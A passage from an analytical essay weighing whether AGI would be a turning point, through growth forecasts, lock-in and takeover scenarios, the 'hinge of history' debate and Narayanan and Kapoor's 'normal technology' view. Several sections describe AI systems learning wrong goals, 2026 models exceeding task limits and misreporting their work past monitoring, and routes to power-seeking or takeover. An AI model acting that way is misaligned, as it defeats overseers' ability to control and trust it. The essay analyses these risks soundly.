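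The elasticity is uncertain. Tadepalli finds values from 0 to 0.83 in the literature on AI and research, and it may be easier to work around a shortage over decades than over a few years, as firms redesign their products and methods. Aghion and colleagues show that if the elasticity is exactly 1, growth can explode even when machines do only part of the work. In one example, automating half the tasks is enough if ideas raise output strongly. The economist Phil Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the published proof, and the result stands. But an elasticity of 1 would also mean that infinite software today would make the economy infinitely productive, which is hard to believe.

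The evidence for slow growth also has problems. To calibrate their model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No records of this exist, so they asked ChatGPT for estimates, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1. The general point about bottlenecks still holds, but their dates for the future deserve little confidence.

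Finally, GDP growth may be a poor measure of AI's effects. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease could keep measured growth low while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly improves people's lives. If AI made medicine, education and entertainment nearly free, they would shrink as a share of spending, and industries where productivity improves slowly would dominate the statistics. Such a change could be large and lasting enough to meet the criteria for a turning point without visibly changing GDP growth.

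### Why some growth estimates are so low

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he forecast the effect of AI on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Jones and Tonetti give his result as an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade.

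Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average savings on those tasks. He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and estimated that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With average cost savings of about 14%, productivity would rise by about 0.66% in total over the decade.

Small changes to the inputs greatly change the estimate. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his estimate. Over a decade that would add about 7% to productivity, a gain similar to those from earlier technologies and far short of explosive growth.

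Acemoglu estimated the effects of AI over ten years, based on studies of the tools available at the time, which helped workers with particular tasks. His figures therefore don't cover AGI. He also left out the possibility that AI would speed up science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within the decade. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel stress this omission in *What AI means for growth and jobs* and argue that AI can raise growth by automating the production of ideas as well as goods.

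If AGI halved the cost of all cognitive labour, which makes up about a third of GDP, Acemoglu's method would give a productivity gain of roughly 17%. That is about 25 times his estimate, and it excludes any effects of faster research.

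## The view that AGI would settle the long-run future

People who take this view expect AGI to permanently determine who or what directs the future. AGI could therefore be a turning point even if it never sped up economic growth. An economy growing at 2% a year could still come under the control of one government, a small group of people or the AI systems themselves, and whoever held power might keep it for thousands of years.

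Proponents of this view usually call such an outcome lock-in, meaning that a set of rulers, values or institutions becomes practically impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines the term more carefully, in a passage the philosopher William MacAskill quotes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. By this definition, a society can keep changing after a lock-in. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might be unrecognizable a thousand years later, but its victory could still have ruled out many possible futures.

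MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The figure is a personal judgement and depends on how plausible each route to lock-in is.

### Extinction and loss of control

Human extinction would meet the tests of size and persistence more clearly than any event in recorded history. Permanent loss of control to AI would meet them almost as clearly, even if people continued to live in comfort.

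The argument that AGI could settle the long-run future usually starts with how far AI might surpass people. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, predicts that systems with human-level generality would quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds people in every capacity, including military ones. It cites board games and the prediction of protein structures, where programs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. These precedents are weaker evidence about the abilities that would matter most in a struggle for control, such as governing a country or fighting a war, because those abilities lack the clear right answers or scores that the programs could train on.

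A very capable AI would be a threat only if it pursued aims that conflicted with human control, or if somebody directed it to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many aims would lead to such a conflict because some means are useful for almost any end, an idea called instrumental convergence. For example, a system cannot achieve any goal once someone has switched it off, and money and computing power help with most projects.

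It supports a longer argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in six steps:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems, which have the goals people intended, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
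4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until all of humanity has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad, also a philosopher, disputes the third and fourth steps. He argues that an agent might not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, since agents have more than one goal. He would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent that seeks power may seek only a limited amount. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. The argument he disputes requires AI systems that would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

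Misalignment comes in degrees too. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Proponents cite experiments in which systems learned the wrong goal. In one, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the brick on end. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but he finds none close to the required severity, and many of the examples involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it refused on moral grounds.

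That reply is weak evidence. It shows that the model knew the right answer, not what a more capable system would do when acting on its own, and Thorstad notes that a system planning to disempower people would gain nothing by announcing it. Carlsmith's fourth step also requires only that *some* systems seek power, whereas Thorstad mostly tests the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek it to a catastrophic degree. However, a few such systems would have to overcome people and all the other AI systems. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping options open, and therefore power. Thorstad argues that these theorems do not show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. His criticisms leave the case for loss of control unproven, but they do not show that the risk is small.

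In 2026 developers could usually get their models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but could not guarantee it. Models sometimes took shortcuts that their developers had forbidden, exceeded the limits of a task or misreported what they had done, and monitoring missed some of these cases. Developers also had no reliable way to determine a model's goals by examining its inner workings. Ordinary failures like these show that control was not yet reliable enough for anyone to entrust a model with an army or a court system, though they do not show that a model is seeking power over people.

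Extinction and loss of control would have different long-run effects. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that an AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilization. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for the long-run future has to judge that the AI's civilization would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilization is better than none. Even if humans went extinct, another civilization might replace ours. MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization at more than half, provided most other mammals survived, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at around half. If both chances were exactly half, extinction would have only a one-in-four chance of leaving the region permanently uninhabited.

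Another of Thorstad's criticisms applies to extinction from any cause. People who think the risk of extinction is high usually also think that an immense future is at stake. Both can be true only if the risk soon falls very low and stays there. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper "High Risk, Low Reward", Thorstad thinks that settling other planets, which some people expect to bring safety, would do little against engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. A stable world order that used AI to suppress dangerous technologies might bring the risk down far enough, and would also be a lock-in.

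### A decisive advantage

AGI could settle the long-run future even if it stayed under human control, if one group used it to overpower everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that the first superintelligence "might well get" one. The goals of that system, or of the people controlling it, would then determine how humanity's descendants or successors used all the resources they could reach in the universe.

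The reasoning depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. An intelligence explosion could therefore turn a small lead into a huge one. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill predicts that even if no small group seized power, one country or alliance would become far stronger than all others.

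For this view to hold, rivals must also fail to steal or copy the leading system. The leader must turn better software into weapons, factories or political influence before anyone can respond. It must be willing to use its advantage, and states with nuclear weapons must be unable to deter it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not gain lasting control of the world. This precedent is only limited evidence against the view, because the early arsenal was small and the American government never seriously attempted conquest.

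A takeover inside one country might be easier. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders or change sides. AI systems loyal to one person could do those jobs. MacAskill imagines Stalin living indefinitely as a digital copy and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with more copies of himself. He also expects people who seize this much power to be crueller than average, and they would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them. A dictator could still decide to reflect or to give up power, but the takeover would be a turning point anyway, because it would have narrowed the range of likely futures and made them depend on one person's choices.

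### Values and institutions that last

Dictatorships have ended for many reasons. Rulers die, they can't choose what the next generation will believe, and their institutions stop serving the purposes they were founded for. New inventions and foreign enemies upset their plans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove the causes that come from human nature. In the Forethought essay's summary of their scheme, a dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent would do four things:

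1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, either by letting it govern or by building every military and police system to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI's neural network in several places, so that no accident could destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the systems in use still have the goals they started with.

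MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, about the American constitution. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI.

Formal institutions are only one means of settling the long-run future. People might stop ageing and hold power indefinitely. They might design AI systems, and later children, to share their values. A dictator whose subjects sincerely approved of the regime would not need secret police. Zealots might be able to edit their own minds so that no evidence could ever change a particular belief.

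Removing outside disruption is harder. MacAskill suggests such disruption could end under a world government, or among several powers that can defend themselves too easily for any to conquer another. He thinks star systems might be easy to defend, in which case whoever claimed them first, or bought them at auction, could keep them forever. Singer, in *The Hinge of History*, recounts Karnofsky's argument that there is a good chance people will start to populate the galaxy this century. Technological change would stop causing upheavals only when there was little left to invent.

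To last very long, a regime needs an extremely low risk of losing power. If that risk is 1% in any given century, the regime has even odds of lasting about 6,900 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its risk would have to be below 0.007% a century. The fourth step of the scheme may also be less secure than it sounds. Even if the digital copy were exact, an AGI restored after a thousand years would know nothing about the world it had to judge. It would have to learn, and learning might change it.

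Rulers would not need such reliability at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", where a government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of collapse falls from one period to the next. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first period. If that chance halves in each later period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If it stays at 10%, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which span about 10,000 years, and it will eventually fall.

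There is little historical precedent for regimes on this scale. The American constitution has lasted more than two centuries, but with many changes. The major religions have lasted much longer, but their followers have split and reinterpreted them many times. Destroying a group has had more lasting effects than ruling one. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't prove that upheaval will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This is logically correct, but the comparison gives no reason to think history is about to settle. Karnofsky, whose essay series also relied on lock-in, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most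 important century"*, and acknowledged that no in-depth technical report supported it.

### Good lock-ins and willing handovers

Lock-in could happen without a tyrant. Two countries might sign a permanent AI-enforced treaty to rule out war between them. People who care about democracy or human rights might try to make their values permanent because they think it reckless to risk a future fascist government.

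AGI could entrench the serious mistakes of well-meaning people. The American constitution of 1787 prevented Congress for twenty years from banning the slave trade. A machine that faithfully enforced the founders' values might have helped to preserve slavery, unless it also enforced their rules for amending the constitution. Lasting institutions can include ways to reconsider, but somebody has to decide in advance which changes to allow. MacAskill also worries that moral progress may depend on new generations who do not fully share their parents' views. If parents and AI developers could choose the views of new generations, progress might stop even in a free society.

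Some people in the AI industry expect humanity to give up control to AI voluntarily, an idea known as "handover". In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a developer at a large AI company says permanent rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists. Teslo distinguishes handover from the rarer view that AI should replace humanity altogether. Ginevra Lily Davis, a writer who holds that view, calls humans a "bootloader", after the small program that starts up a computer.

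The blogger Scott Alexander defends handing control to a godlike AI, provided people have first satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. In that case, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity." If people could meet that condition, the argument would be strong. Such an AI would foresee the consequences of a policy better than any parliament, and politicians who overruled it would often produce results that their own voters liked less. Faster technological change could also give leaders good reason to rely on AI, because they would have less time to make decisions. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that if a century of technological change happened in ten years, an event like the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that with only 24 hours to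 decide, the American side would probably have acted more aggressively.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, when most of humanity would have consented to its rule, and what democracy would mean afterwards. The first objection is the most serious, because Alexander's whole case depends on a test that nobody yet knows how to perform. The objections about consent would remain even if the AI passed the test. A great deal also depends on whether people could take back control, since an AI that returned power on request would be a very influential adviser, but its rule would be a lock-in if it refused, however kindly it governed.

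### Whether this is the most influential time

All of these routes imply that people alive now, or soon, have extraordinary influence over the long-run future. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", although he was thinking of the next few centuries. MacAskill used to argue that such claims are probably false, and his argument does not depend on the details of the technology.

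Human civilization might last for a very long time, and only one century can be the most influential. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and each is equally likely. The probability that it is this one is 1 in 10,000 before considering any evidence, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. Evidence changes the odds by a multiple called the Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

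odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

To reach even odds, the evidence must be 9,999 times more likely if this is the most influential century than if it is not.

MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, started from a lower probability, 1 in 100,000, and found that raising it even to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10,000. A typical positive result in a randomized trial has a factor of around 3, and statisticians call 100 "decisive". He doubted that informal arguments about future technology could be stronger than that. He reasoned that people in perhaps one century in a hundred have had striking but false evidence that theirs was the crucial time, so the factor for the present is at most 100.

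MacAskill also found the conclusion suspicious. People who conclude that they live at the most important time ever should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, just as someone who deals a supposedly shuffled pack in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. People easily overrate the events around them. His example is Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who urged the ruler to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The ruler unified China in 221 BCE, and his dynasty fell about fifteen years later. But the unified empire became the model for later dynasties, so Li Si was partly right.

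Toby Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that the conclusion depends mostly on the starting probability, which should not be equal for all centuries because an early extinction or permanent lock-in would prevent any later one. He proposed a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: if something has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000 for the coming century. Ord thought it better to count lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the chance becomes about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with a variant of the rule.

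The table shows how much the choice matters.

| How the starting probability is set | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed for even odds | Probability after evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 equally likely centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 equally likely centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 1,999 | 5% |
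| Variant of the rule, counting lives | 1 in 40 | 39 | 72% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 19 | 84% |

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for similar questions. For example, the first person would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person of all time. The result also depends on whether counting starts with the first mammals, the first humans or the first factories. Ord agreed that the rule does not suit superlatives in general and defended it only for events that rule out later ones. He added that MacAskill's method reaches too strong a conclusion, since it gives extinction or lock-in in the next century almost no chance before anyone has looked at the evidence.

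The two were partly discussing different claims. Ord's figures are for the chance of a decisive event this century, while MacAskill's are for the chance that this is the time when an altruist can do the most good with a given amount of resources, which also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer whose choice happened to shape all later history would have lived at what MacAskill calls a "pivotal" time, but would have had little influence in his sense because they could not have known what was at stake. Ord's question is more relevant here, since whether AGI would be a turning point depends on whether the time is pivotal. MacAskill's is more relevant to whether to act now or save resources for later.

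Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different problem. MacAskill's later version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive to have an astronomical number of descendants, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. If survival is uncertain, the number of remaining centuries, N, is uncertain too, and the correct starting probability is the average of 1/N. It is not 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of 10,000. The average of N is about 9,000, which suggests a probability of 1 in 9,000. The correct figure is

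0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.1

or about 1 in 10. Most of it comes from the case in which no later century exists to compete with this one. That may look like a trick, but it is also the case in which preventing extinction would have mattered most.

Others defend the claim by arguing that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on a single planet, and today's growth, as Karnofsky's arithmetic showed, can't last. According to *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, MacAskill has some sympathy with the argument from growth but thinks it shows only that the most important time may fall in the next few thousand years. Fast growth could even reduce people's influence by making it harder to plan. The concept also lacks a settled definition. Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, tested several definitions against three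 criteria, including whether they help with decisions, and found none that fully met all three.

In 2019 MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, but he has since changed his mind. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours he said that people who reasoned from the mechanisms behind a trend had made better predictions about things like COVID-19, solar power and AI than people who expected the world to carry on as usual. He admitted that he had tested this only informally and that expert forecasters did not share many of his new views. He also argued, more specifically, that the present is unusual because investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. This can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring an unusually large amount of progress towards AGI. His argument is a good reason to expect AGI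 sooner than a steady trend would suggest, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could use AGI to hold power for a thousand years.

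## The view that AGI would spread slowly, like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AGI would cause very little by itself, in contrast to the forecasts that it would cause explosive growth or permanent lock-in. They expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organizations change the way they work. On this view, the spread of AI could be a turning point even though the arrival of AGI would not be.

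Narayanan and Kapoor made the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. About two weeks later, they applied it to AGI in "AGI is not a milestone", published in AI Snake Oil.

### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning a tool that people can keep under control rather than a new species with plans of its own. The label does not imply small effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They intend it as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. They call the prediction their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They do not try to predict the more distant future, and write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world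 but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

They expect work to change greatly. In slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicted that most human tasks would consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compared this to the near-total redefinition of work in the Industrial Revolution.

The word "normal" has annoyed people on both sides. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, rejects the label from the sceptical side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to signal their disagreement with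 people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The argument rests on a distinction between three stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use them. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, including the changes that people and institutions make to benefit from them. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

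Narayanan's slides further divide diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organizations and governments. Each stage has its own obstacles and its own measures of progress.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Making a capable model reliable enough to sell |
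| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product; safety |
| Adaptation | Services tailored closely to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganization, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is therefore evidence only about the first row. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work. The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades.

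Suppose a new capability takes two years to invent, three more to turn into a dependable product and twenty more to spread through an industry. If AGI eliminated the first stage, the process would take 23 years instead of 25. This calculation holds only if better AI would not shorten the later stages, and most of the dispute with critics is about whether it would.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish diffusion from deployment, which only means making a product available. A company can now release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas people in the 1990s started using the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and they tried it at work or at a friend's house. They think this makes AI seem to spread faster than it does. In 2025, nearly a year after OpenAI's ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users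 chose one on any given day.

The rest of that story is less favourable to them. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which picked the model automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. A better product caused the increase, which fits the three-stage scheme, but the increase was almost immediate. Some obstacles that seem to come from people learning slowly disappear when a developer removes the need to learn.

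### How factories adopted electricity

The main historical evidence is the electrification of American factories, a case the economist Paul David made famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At the time, firms had invested heavily in computers, yet productivity had hardly improved. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had written: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity.

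*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a study of the same transition, describes the factory system that electricity replaced. A typical factory had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Large plants had thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and thousands of oilers that workers had to fill every day.

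Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, including the factory layout and the wasteful shafts. This let them buy power from a distant waterfall. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

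Some engineers then proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The final step was the "unit drive", a separate motor for every machine, which factories began adopting widely in the 1920s. As the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains, managers could now arrange machines in the order the work required, as on a production line. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could also build lighter, single-storey factories.

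The table combines Devine's figures for power with the indexes of productivity he reports for American manufacturing.

| Year | Power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Electric motors about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Steam still about 80% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Electricity overtaking steam | 187 | 49 |
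| 1929 | Electric motors about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour worked rose by 72% in the 1920s, almost as much as in the previous forty years combined. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, began to rise. These gains came roughly forty years after electric motors were first used in factories, when most factory power was already electric.

According to David, the delay arose partly because mills with working shafts were still worth running, so owners tended to wait until they needed a new building. Few people knew how to design the new factories, either. In a passage quoted in *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, David writes that the new design required working out the details for many kinds of plant in many places, which built up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers".

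The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor well in showing that a better source of power did little until people redesigned the work around it, but it is weaker evidence for how long AI would take. David estimated that the growth of electric motors could account for only about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The delay may also be getting shorter. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) reports Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised productivity only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. Crafts also found that computing brought gains much sooner than early steam had. Computers still took a long time to raise productivity. The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, dates their productivity surge to the late 1990s, about a decade after Solow's remark.

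Electricity may also be the wrong comparison because AI could help people work out how to use it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. A light bulb raises output per hour as it spreads, but growth returns to normal once everybody has one. A dynamo leads to many further inventions, and a microscope makes research more productive. Factories had to wait for people to work out how to use the dynamo, but an AI that also resembled a microscope could help with that work.

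### Why AGI would not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no level of capability would bring sudden effects. Even if everyone agreed that a system was AGI, firms would still need useful products, trained staff, new ways of working and laws that permitted them. Meanwhile, as AI made some tasks cheap, workers would move to tasks it had not yet taken over. The point at which AI began to have large effects would also differ between industries, because each needs its own products.

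Radiology is one of Narayanan's examples. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would surpass them within five years. Official projections later showed the profession growing for decades. Narayanan points out that nobody has identified a particular ability that keeps radiologists ahead of AI, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

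They apply the same reasoning to science and to AI research. Making discoveries easier would not necessarily speed up scientific progress, since they don't think the production of new findings is what holds science back. AI research is also limited by factors such as the need to collect real-world data. They acknowledge that AI might still improve itself without limit, which could have some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for this. But they treat it as a separate question from AGI, because either could happen without the other.

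This view also contradicts the idea that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could keep its secrets at that scale. They put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind American ones in 2025. If AI takes decades to change an economy, a lead of a few months matters little, and the advantage goes to the country that uses AI best. They thought China was further behind in digitization, cloud computing and workforce training.

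The reply is persuasive about economic competition, but they say in a footnote that they have not analysed military AI. A decisive advantage would depend largely on weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks. An army or intelligence agency can adopt a system by order, without waiting for a market, though it still has to train people and buy equipment. Their argument therefore largely fails to address a military race, which is the most dangerous kind.

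If AGI has no immediate effects, people won't be able to recognize its importance when it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that a system's effects depend on choices people make after its release. Someone who calls a system AGI, meaning that it will transform the world, can therefore be proved right only in retrospect. In their guide, they add that people might not know even then.

That argument works if AGI is defined by its effects. If it is defined by performance, experts could in principle recognize it by testing a system on a wide sample of cognitive work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any simulation could capture the messiness of real jobs. The quarrel over GPT-6 Astra also suggests that agreement would be slow, but a capability can exist before people agree on how to measure it.

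### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who fear losing control of AI confuse capability with power when they assume, as they usually do, that a sufficiently capable system would be hard to contain. They define capability as a property of the system itself, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people let the system do.

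They illustrate the difference with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Some items on Amodei's list, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing good novels, are capabilities. Others, such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions, are things a system can do only if somebody gives it the accounts, equipment and authority. They argue that people can keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes. They expect companies to do so because careless deployment is bad for business, and they want regulation where that motive is too weak.

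The distinction is sound, and it exposes a gap in arguments that infer domination directly from intelligence, but it is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor take it to be. As AI becomes more capable, firms and armies come under pressure to hand it power, because one that checks every decision may lose to one that does not. A company has good reason to supervise a self-driving car, whose crashes are public and expensive, but less reason to supervise a system whose harms fall on outsiders or stay hidden. Oversight also requires that the system stay within the limits people set, which developers could not yet guarantee in 2026.

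### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani when the three announced a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects.

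Kapoor and colleagues reject two views of AI. Some people take only its potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Others take only the obstacles seriously, treating existing professions and rules as fixed and wanting AI to fit around them. Against this second view, Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

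Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the quadrant that takes both seriously, and give medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. They agree with the sceptic, but think the useful work begins with asking whether computer simulations or different regulation could make testing faster.

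The restatement concedes more about self-improving AI than the earlier work did. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had barely discussed it because better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the system. They also thought the field was nowhere near it, though they acknowledged in a footnote that it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In 2026 the new group listed measuring progress towards it first on its research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues now write that they take it seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

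They still hold their central claim that human and organizational change will set the pace. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it is improving rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That result is good evidence about the agents of 2026 but little evidence about AGI, which by definition would have closed most of the gap.

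### AGI as a sales story

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, goes further and treats AGI mainly as a story that benefits the companies selling it. Its 2025 report argues that the promise of AGI, always a short way off, keeps money flowing into data centres and makes the industry's course look inevitable. The report says this promise also gives governments an excuse to put off dealing with the harms of existing systems. It makes technologists into authorities on medicine or education, and denies nurses and other workers the say they should have in changes that affect them. The report's most telling example is an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI as AI able to create $100 billion in profits. The report argues that even warnings of extinction help the industry, because they make its products seem all-powerful.

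The financial motive is real, and Narayanan and Kapoor also note that companies have enormous incentives to declare that they have built AGI. This is a good reason to discount such announcements, but it does not show that AGI is impossible or would matter little, since a company would advertise a transformative product whether or not it had one. The report's technical evidence has held up less well than its economic argument. The report relied on the weakness of the models then available and on a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI.

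### Could AI speed its own adoption?

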